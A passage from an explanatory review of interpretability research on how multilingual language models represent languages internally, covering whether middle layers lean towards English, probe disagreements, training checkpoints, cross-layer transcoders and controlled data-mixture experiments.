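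It would help to know which languages the pivots are. If Galician sentences regularly landed in the Spanish or Portuguese cloud, that would suggest structure instead of noise. Bayazit and colleagues group all the non-English pivots together, but *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the model's successor, describes a relevant experiment on the 8-billion-parameter model. When the researchers suppressed the direction in activation space for a language with a lot of training text, the model became worse at translating a related language with less, such as Galician or Afrikaans. Suppressing the smaller language's direction had almost no effect on the larger one.

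This is causal evidence that some languages in Apertus depend on a related language, and it makes non-English pivots more plausible for small languages. It is less relevant to the exam questions, which are in large languages such as Arabic, French and Chinese. The report gives only a short summary of the finding, and the platform that hosts it also accepts exploratory studies. An ablation also doesn't show that the model processes Galician through Spanish, because the two languages may share a representation that the model learned mostly from Spanish text.

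### Changes during training

Bayazit and colleagues compared ten public checkpoints from Apertus with ten from OLMo-2, matched by number of training tokens. They applied the geometry probe and a logit-lens probe to sentences in 21 languages.

In Apertus, the results of both probes changed sharply between about 20 and 40 per cent of the way through the checkpoints, after which dominance in the late layers reached about 0.9. In OLMo-2, dominance under the geometry probe was high from the first checkpoint, while dominance under the lens settled over the first 20 to 30 per cent. Confident pivots were rare in OLMo-2 under the geometry probe but moderately common under the lens, where they slowly increased. Bayazit and colleagues see this as typical of English-centred training, in which the model separates its languages early but the words it can decode keep an English bias.

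The percentages are relative to the range of checkpoints tested, from 210 billion to about 4 trillion tokens, which covers nearly all of OLMo-2's training but only about a quarter of Apertus's. Apertus's transition therefore falls between roughly 0.8 and 1.7 trillion tokens, or 5 to 11 per cent of its full run. Only two of the ten checkpoints lie in that interval, so the change may be less sudden than it looks. No checkpoint covers the remaining 11 trillion tokens.

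Changing the number of directions the geometry probe keeps could make the dominance it measures jump, but it would not affect the lens, which does not use those directions. Dominance jumped in both probes at about the same time, so something in Apertus probably changed. But most of the change was in the last quarter of the layers, where the model prepares its output. This makes it better evidence of when Apertus learned to commit to an output language than of how its middle layers came to be shared.

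Agreement between the two probes stayed low throughout training in both models and was lowest in Apertus. This is hard to reconcile with the late-layer dominance. If both probes assign about 90 per cent probability to one language but seldom to the same one, at least one of them must often assign high probability to the wrong language.

The geometry probe is more likely to be at fault, because its probabilities can easily become too extreme. It treats every direction in its clouds as independent, so small differences compound. If each of 100 directions made Spanish 1.05 times as likely as Portuguese (an invented number), together they would make it about 130 times as likely, and the probe would give Spanish a probability of more than 99 per cent. If many of those directions carry the same information, most of that confidence is false. The low agreement is also hard to reconcile with the exam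 questions, where the two kinds of probe gave similar average probabilities for Apertus in the late layers. The sentence test has more candidate languages, several of them closely related, which may account for part of the difference.

Instruction tuning changed the estimates much less than pretraining did. Bayazit and colleagues expected it to push the estimates towards English, because instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining data. But base models and their instruction-tuned versions differed only modestly, with no systematic shift towards English and some exceptions in individual models.

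That result helps a little in interpreting the Aya-23 measurements, which reflect both multilingual instruction tuning and an unknown pretraining mix. If instruction tuning generally has a small effect, more of Aya-23's behaviour probably comes from pretraining. But the comparison includes no base version of Aya-23, and the model's instruction data was far more multilingual than most.

### Ranking models by exam score

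To relate English dominance to how multilingual a model is, Bayazit and colleagues rank the models by accuracy on INCLUDE, averaged over 44 language groups, because not all the training mixes are public. They also report two scores based on how well each model predicts text, one of which is bits per byte (lower is better). The table compares two of their scores with what is known about the training text.

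| Model | INCLUDE accuracy | Bits per byte | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 53.1 | 0.97 | about 56% English |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.9 | 1.05 | about 8% multilingual |
| EuroLLM-9B | 43.3 | 1.11 | about 48% English |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1 | 1.26 | unpublished |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8 | 1.30 | mostly English |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7 | 1.22 | about 90% English |

The models rank differently by accuracy than by English share. Llama-3.1 is more accurate than EuroLLM, although its training text is far more English, probably because of the size of its corpus and its general ability. Aya-23 is again at a disadvantage because it supports about half as many languages as INCLUDE has language groups.

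Accuracy is also uninformative at low scores. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scores 26.2, almost as much as Llama-2. Measured in bits per byte, Aya-23 does worse than Llama-2, which would reverse the ranking that matches the translation test. But bits per byte has its own bias, because byte counts differ between scripts.

Llama-3.1 and Apertus are the most useful pair to compare here. They are only about four points apart on INCLUDE, but the logit lens decodes a lot of English from Llama-3.1 and little from Apertus. If multilingual ability determined how much English the lens decodes, their results should be more alike. Their training mixes differ much more than their scores, which makes the mix a more likely explanation. This evidence is limited, though, because it comes from only two models, which differ in vocabulary, data and developer. Bayazit and colleagues also conclude that a model's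 multilinguality does not determine how its latent language changes through the layers.

### What is missing for EuroLLM

Bayazit and colleagues give scores for both EuroLLM-9B and its instruction-tuned version among the 12 models. Instruction tuning raised INCLUDE accuracy from 43.3 to 47.8 and made text prediction slightly worse, from 1.11 to 1.17 bits per byte. The researchers don't single out EuroLLM when discussing the probes. Its rank between Aya-23 and Llama-3.1 doesn't help predict how strongly English competes in it either, because English was a strong competitor in Llama-3.1 and a weaker one in Aya-23.

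This gap is unfortunate because EuroLLM could separate two explanations that Apertus can't. Its English share is slightly lower than Apertus's, but a far larger part of its training text consists of translations paired with English. If the English share determines the latent language, the two models should have similar middle layers. If translation practice matters more, EuroLLM's middle layers should favor English more than Apertus's do.

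The closest existing work is *When Meanings Meet* (2026), which used activation patching to copy concepts between languages in EuroLLM checkpoints. It used the largest and most varied set of concepts in such a study so far, and found that shared concept spaces arise early in pretraining. In BLOOM, languages also came to share concept neurons mostly early in training. As with Aya-23, the EuroLLM patching results don't show whether the shared space is neutral or leans towards English.

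Bayazit and colleagues limited their comparison over training to OLMo-2 and Apertus, which they describe as the two families with public checkpoints. The EuroLLM checkpoints in *When Meanings Meet* are closer together than those in earlier studies of multilingual models, so the same three probes could be applied to EuroLLM at shorter training intervals than they were to Apertus.

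## Small models trained with English at 90, 20 and 0 per cent

The models compared so far differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the English share. Apertus and Llama-2, for example, have different vocabularies, developers and amounts of training text, as well as different language mixes. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models that are alike except for the mix of languages. Under every mix, the middle layers of their 12-layer models relied on features that respond to several languages.

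The experiment measures how widely languages share a feature, but not which language the feature is closest to. It therefore provides good evidence that sharing doesn't depend on English, but much weaker evidence about whether a large proportion of English in the training data brings the shared layers closer to English.

### Five mixes and one tokenizer

The models use five languages: English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The main ones follow the design of GPT-2, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and were trained on web text. Four of them have an English share of 90, 70, 50 or 20 per cent, with the rest divided equally among the other languages. A fifth was trained without English. Each was trained on about 3.55 billion tokens, which gives the following amounts.

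| English share | English tokens | Share of each other language | Tokens in each other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,195 million | 2.5% | 89 million |
| 70% | 2,485 million | 7.5% | 266 million |
| 50% | 1,775 million | 12.5% | 444 million |
| 20% | 710 million | 20% | 710 million |
| 0% | 0 | 25% | 888 million |

Harrasse and colleagues trained one tokenizer on equal amounts of text in the five languages and used it for all the models. Differences between the models therefore can't come from the vocabulary, which Wendler and colleagues had suspected of affecting the detour through English.

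However, the tokenizer uses an average of 1.97 tokens for an Arabic word and 1.53 for an English word, so equal token counts give a model about 22 per cent fewer Arabic words than English words. Most of the Arabic tokens are also fragments with no meaning of their own. The researchers found that the first few layers, up to layer 3, mainly reassemble Arabic words.

They also trained four smaller models, with 4 layers and about 68 million parameters, on simple short stories translated into all five languages.

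### How a cross-layer transcoder works

The features come from a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that Brinkmann and colleagues used on Aya-23. Whereas an autoencoder breaks down a hidden state, a transcoder describes a computation. It reads the hidden state that enters a layer's feed-forward block and predicts, from a few active features, what the block will add. In the cross-layer version, the features of one layer also help to predict the output of the feed-forward blocks in all later layers:

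z_k = ReLU(E_k h_k + b_k)

m_j ≈ D_(1→j) z_1 + D_(2→j) z_2 + … + D_(j→j) z_j + c_j

Here h_k is the hidden state entering the block at layer k, z_k lists how active each feature of that layer is, and m_j is the output of the block at layer j. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training sets the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c, and penalizes having many features active at once. Each layer has 24,576 features.

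A concept that persists through several layers can then appear as one feature at the layer where it arises, rather than as a separate feature in each layer. This makes it practical to draw an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the model's next word.

Harrasse and colleagues trained the transcoders on equal samples of the five languages, even for the model with 90 per cent English. This avoided a weakness of the Aya-23 comparison, whose autoencoder was trained on mostly English text. But the researchers stopped training once a transcoder explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in the blocks' outputs, so the transcoders may miss a good part of what the blocks do. The method also leaves out attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, so it does not detect any sharing that happens there.

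### The multilingual score

For each feature, the researchers took the 100 text sequences, each 16 tokens long, that activated it most strongly. They counted how many of the sequences were in each language, turned the counts into shares p(ℓ), and computed the entropy of the shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = −(the sum of p(ℓ) log p(ℓ) over the five languages) / log 5

The table shows two features with invented counts. The first responds to mentions of flowers and the second to German articles.

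| Feature | English | German | French | Arabic | Chinese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 24 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 1.00 |
| German articles | 1 | 96 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |

A layer's score is the average over its features, weighted by how often each is active. A layer with only these two features would score 0.57 if both were equally active. But articles are much more common than flowers, and if the second feature were active four times as often as the first, the layer would score 0.31.

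In the 12-layer models the score was low in the first layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. This pattern held for every share of English, including zero, where the score peaked at layers 5 and 6. Harrasse and colleagues also found it in Llama-3.2-1B, a much larger model from Meta, except for a jump at the last layer, which they attributed to the training of its transcoder. When they repeated the calculation on a broad sample of text instead of each feature's top 100 sequences, the scores were higher but followed the same overall trend.

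Attribution graphs for individual sentences show that the model's middle layers used groups of features shared by several languages when it had to complete a list of the seasons or the days of the week. When the next word was a preposition, most of the features belonged to one language. Schut and colleagues found a similar split between content words and small grammatical words in Aya-23.

### An English tilt could leave the score unchanged

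Suppose that the flower feature raises the output score of the English word by 3 and the scores of the other four words by 2 (invented numbers), while a second version of the feature raises all five by 2. Both versions would respond to flowers in every language and have a multilingual score of 1.00, but a logit lens would favour English only for the first. The multilingual score doesn't capture this difference because it depends on which texts activate a feature, whereas a latent language depends on what the resulting hidden state lies close to.

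Harrasse and colleagues use "pivot language" to mean the shared features, not a pivot of the kind found in Llama-2. They didn't report which language the logit lens decodes from the middle layers under each mix, which would be the result most comparable with the Llama-2 experiment.

The score would catch one kind of tilt, where a feature responds to all languages but most strongly to English, because the feature's top 100 sequences would be mostly English and its score would fall. The score would fall just as far for a feature that preferred Arabic, but the language counts behind it would show which language the feature preferred. Comparing those counts layer by layer between the 90 and 20 per cent models would be a simple test.

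Some examples suggest that the share of English in training affects how strongly other languages use the shared features. The researchers asked each model for the opposite of "men". In the model trained with 90 per cent English, the graph for the Arabic prompt had no group of features for men and women, and the model failed. The group appeared in the models with 50 per cent English or less, and adding it by hand to the 90 per cent model made it answer correctly. English prompts activated the relevant features most strongly in every training mix, but the gap between English and the other languages narrowed as the mix became more equal.

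In other examples, some graphs for the 90 per cent model had no group of English features in the late layers, which Harrasse and colleagues take as a sign that the model doesn't always rely on English for meaning. Each example is a single prompt, and the researchers grouped the features by hand, so neither these examples nor the earlier ones can show how common the behaviour is.

### The features that set the output language

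The researchers found a small set of features in the last layers that are active on 50 to 100 per cent of the tokens in one language. Most of the features that are active very often belong to a single language. The tokens that don't activate them come mainly at the start of a text, where the language is still unclear, especially if it could be English, French or German. The graphs suggest that the late features get information about the language directly from the input tokens and from features in the early layers.

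Harrasse and colleagues tested the late features by switching off those for one language and switching on those for another, using the activity they had recorded on a translated prompt. The right word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but it usually reached first place only when they changed more features or tried a range of strengths. The late features therefore influence the choice of language but don't fully control it.

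This fits the patching evidence from larger models that the concept and the output language can change separately, and the view that BLOOM's English output came from a default rather than from its concept neurons. The researchers report that dominant languages have fewer of these very frequent features, and suggest that English is a default output language that needs less of a signal than the others.

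They then continued training a model on Arabic, Chinese or German alone, updated its transcoder to match, and compared the old and new features. The features changed most in the late layers. In Aya-23, Bafna and colleagues traced many failed translations to these layers, where the model had the right concept but did not produce the word in the target language. If that is generally why models do worse in some languages, poor performance in a language is weak evidence about whether it shares the middle layers with other languages.

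### Is the shared space a property of the architecture?

Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared space is "a fundamental architectural property" and not a product of English dominance. There is good support for ruling out English dominance, since the rise and fall appeared without any English and also without any dominant language. But the 12-layer models all have the same architecture and differ only in their training data, so comparing them can show that the mix of languages makes little difference, but not that the architecture is the cause.

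The 4-layer models, which have a different architecture, complicate the claim because their score was about the same in every layer. The researchers suggest that a model needs a minimum size for the pattern to appear. But these models also trained on less text, and on translations of the same stories, so the data could be the cause. The models could also share many features and still have a flat curve, if the amount of sharing is similar in all four layers.

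Other causes are possible. The first layers have to process tokens that mostly belong to one language or script, and the last layers have to choose such tokens, so any model that shares anything across languages is likely to share most in its middle layers. Sharing could also arise because digits, names and punctuation occur in all the languages, and because texts in different languages describe the same world.

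Harrasse and colleagues write that the data mix partly drives the shared space, with English as a point of convergence. Their evidence is that features specific to other languages overlap with those specific to English by about 77 per cent in the model trained with 20 per cent English and 84 per cent in the model trained with 90 per cent. In the model with 20 per cent English, the features of the other four languages overlap with one another by 89 per cent.

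The researchers must have calculated these figures differently from how they describe. They count a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature can be specific to two languages only if exactly half of its sequences are in each, so the overlap should be close to zero. It is also odd that Chinese and Arabic overlap more than French and German (86.6 against 78.1 per cent). Until someone explains the figures, they can't be used as evidence for a pull towards English.

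### Copies of English

In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) made two languages out of English by duplicating its vocabulary. Each training sequence uses either the original tokens or the copies. The two languages have the same grammar, meanings and word frequencies but no tokens in common, so the model has to learn that they are equivalent. If the architecture alone produced a shared space, the two languages should end up sharing almost everything.

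The researchers trained 12-layer models with 85 million parameters, not counting the embeddings, on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. To measure whether one language helps another, they used *token efficiency*:

token efficiency = (tokens that a single-language model would need to predict the language equally well) / (tokens of the language that the multilingual model saw)

A value above 1 means the other languages improved performance, and a value below 1 means they reduced it. The table gives results for one copy, the smaller language when the shares are unequal. Lower perplexity is better.

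| Training mix | Tokens in the copy | Perplexity | Token efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two languages, 50% each | 600 million | 26.1 | 0.89 |
| Two languages, 90% and 10% | 120 million | 32.8 | 2.08 |
| Ten languages, 10% each | 120 million | 35.7 | 1.67 |
| Ten languages, 50% and nine of 5.6% | 67 million | 33.4 | 3.56 |

With two equal languages, the model did worse than a single-language model trained on half the text, which had a perplexity of 25.3. It hardly used what it learned in one copy to predict the other. With a 90/10 split, the model performed on the smaller copy as if it had seen twice as much of it. Sharing was therefore stronger with a dominant language, the opposite of what one might expect if balance encourages a common space.

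Training on equal amounts of ten languages still produced mechanisms shared across them. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity can't maintain a separate mechanism for each language, as Riemenschneider and Frank proposed for BLOOM. Limited capacity may also explain why the equal mixes of five and four languages in the other experiment gave shared features, although those languages also had some tokens in common, which helps considerably. The balanced model improved markedly when the two copies of English shared even a small part of their vocabulary.

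In the two-language case, more training widened the gap between the 50/50 and 90/10 mixes. The efficiency of the 50/50 mix fell from 0.89 to 0.64 when the amount of text tripled, while the efficiency of the smaller copy in the 90/10 mix rose above 3 when the text doubled. At 4.8 billion tokens, the 90/10 model predicted both copies better than the 50/50 model did.

The order of the training text also mattered. One model was trained on a 90/10 mix of the two copies in the first half of training and the reverse in the second, so each copy made up half of the text overall. With 2.4 billion tokens, its perplexities on the two copies were 22.8 and 20.4, against 23.3 for both under a constant 50/50 mix. Two models with the same overall shares can therefore differ in how much training on one language improves performance on the other.

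### English and French behave differently

Schäfer and colleagues also compared hidden states directly by running equivalent sentences through the model and taking the cosine similarity between matching tokens. The table shows this similarity for selected layers, with English and French kept in separate vocabularies.

| Layer | Two copies, 50/50 | Two copies, 90/10 | English–French, 50/50 | English–French, 90/10 |
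|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 12 | −0.21 | 0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |

Similarity peaks in the middle layers or slightly earlier under every mix, as in the curves for multilingual features. Having a dominant language raised similarity between the two copies at all layers, most of all at layers 9 to 11, but made almost no difference for English and French. Gradients, the adjustments that each sentence would make to the model during training, followed the same pattern. Gradient similarity between the two copies was 0.07 under equal shares and 0.53 under a 90/10 split. For English and French with a merged vocabulary, it was 0.17 under equal shares and 0.14 under a 90/10 split.

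The similarities in the table may be inflated, because the hidden states could lie in a narrow cone, as BLOOM's do. At layer 4, the balanced model had a similarity of 0.88 between two languages that hardly helped each other. Comparing the mixes is more informative than any single value, but the width of the cone may also change with the mix.

French gained some benefit from a large share of English. With a merged vocabulary and 10 per cent French, its token efficiency was 1.27, but this advantage shrank and then disappeared with longer training. The researchers call their evidence on the role of imbalance in real languages inconclusive. They suspect that models of this size rely on surface patterns, which French mostly doesn't share with English as copies of English do, and that larger models might make more use of the meaning the languages have in common.

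In both experiments, the language mix had little effect on the overall shape of sharing between real languages. This isn't guaranteed, since with the copies the same architecture shared much or little depending on the proportions.

Copied languages would also allow the cleanest test of the pivot question. When a model trained on the 90/10 mix reads text in the smaller copy, the logit lens could show whether the middle layers decode to tokens of the larger one. The two copies differ only in how often the model saw them, so any bias towards the larger copy would have to come from its share of the training data. Schäfer and colleagues measured how similar the two sets of hidden states are, but similarity is symmetrical and can't show a bias towards either copy.

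### Nine languages, half of the text English

Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, used the logit lens on a model with a controlled mix. Their 24-layer model has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 50 per cent English and 6.25 per cent each of German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian, Chinese and Japanese. English has eight times as much text as any other language, which puts the mix between those of BLOOM and Apertus. They did not deliberately include translated text, and estimated that between 0.2 and 1.6 per cent of sentences happened to have a translation in another language, depending on the pair.

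They asked the model to translate single words between all pairs of languages, using prompts like those used on Llama-2. At every layer, they measured the log probability of the answer in each of the nine languages. They counted English as a separate group only when it was neither the source nor the target language, so any lead for English would mean it was a pivot in the strict sense.

In the lower and middle layers, the nine languages had similar scores. From layer 15, the score of the source-language word began to rise faster than the others, and later in training the correct translation's score did too. Scores for the other languages rose modestly, led by English, then languages that share the target language's script, then the rest.

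The English signal is weaker than in Llama-2, where the English word clearly dominated for 30 of 80 layers. Here the correct translation's strongest competitor was the word in the prompt, which the model often copied. English's small lead is consistent with a shared space that leans slightly towards English, but it may also reflect how common English words are in the training text. Körner and colleagues attribute English's generally higher scores to its dominance in training.

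Similar log probabilities in the middle layers are weak evidence of neutrality, because nine words that all have almost no probability will also look alike. The researchers also note that the lens treats long and short words differently and favours some scripts.

The model also still translated poorly. After 37 billion tokens, 32.1 per cent of its translations were correct, compared with 61.1 per cent for EuroLLM-1.7B, a model of the same size trained on about 4 trillion tokens. An English stage could still develop with more training.

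In a test that did not depend on the lens, the researchers replaced the finished model's middle layers (10 to 15) with the same layers from earlier in training. With middle layers from about halfway through training, the combined model reached 90 per cent of the finished model's accuracy. The shared mechanism was therefore largely in place well before the whole model could use it to translate. *When Meanings Meet* had found the same early development in EuroLLM.

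### The share of English or the amount of other text

When the total amount of training text is fixed, raising the English share reduces the amount of text in every other language. The models with 20 per cent English, for instance, were trained on eight times as much Arabic as those with 90 per cent, so either change could explain a difference between them. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, using models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters trained on 30 languages. In one series, they kept the total at 100 billion tokens and varied the English share from 0 to 100 per cent. In the other, they kept the non-English text at 90 billion tokens and added English, up to a total of 225 billion.

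When the total amount of training text was fixed, predictions in the other languages held steady up to about 40 per cent English and then got worse. When the amount of non-English text was fixed instead, those predictions were largely unaffected even at 60 per cent English. Performance in the other languages therefore depended on how much training text was in those languages, not on the share of English.

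Foroutan and colleagues measured prediction and benchmark scores, not hidden states, so their findings may not apply to latent languages. The comparison of Apertus and Llama-2 left open whether the English signal in the middle layers depends more on the amount of other text or on the proportion of English, and their two series could be used to test this. If the signal stayed weak as English was added to a fixed amount of other text, the amount of other text would be the better explanation, but if it grew, the proportion of English would be. A test should use both a decoding and a geometry probe, because Bayazit and colleagues found that the two seldom agree.

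They also tested whether languages gain more from a large relative than from English, by training models on mostly Slavic languages with either English or Russian as the largest language. Up to a share of 50 per cent, the two were about equally useful to the smaller languages. Russian was slightly better from 60 per cent, when little text remained in the smaller languages, and a combination of both was best overall. If the models relied mainly on a related language to handle the smaller ones, Russian should have been better at much lower shares.
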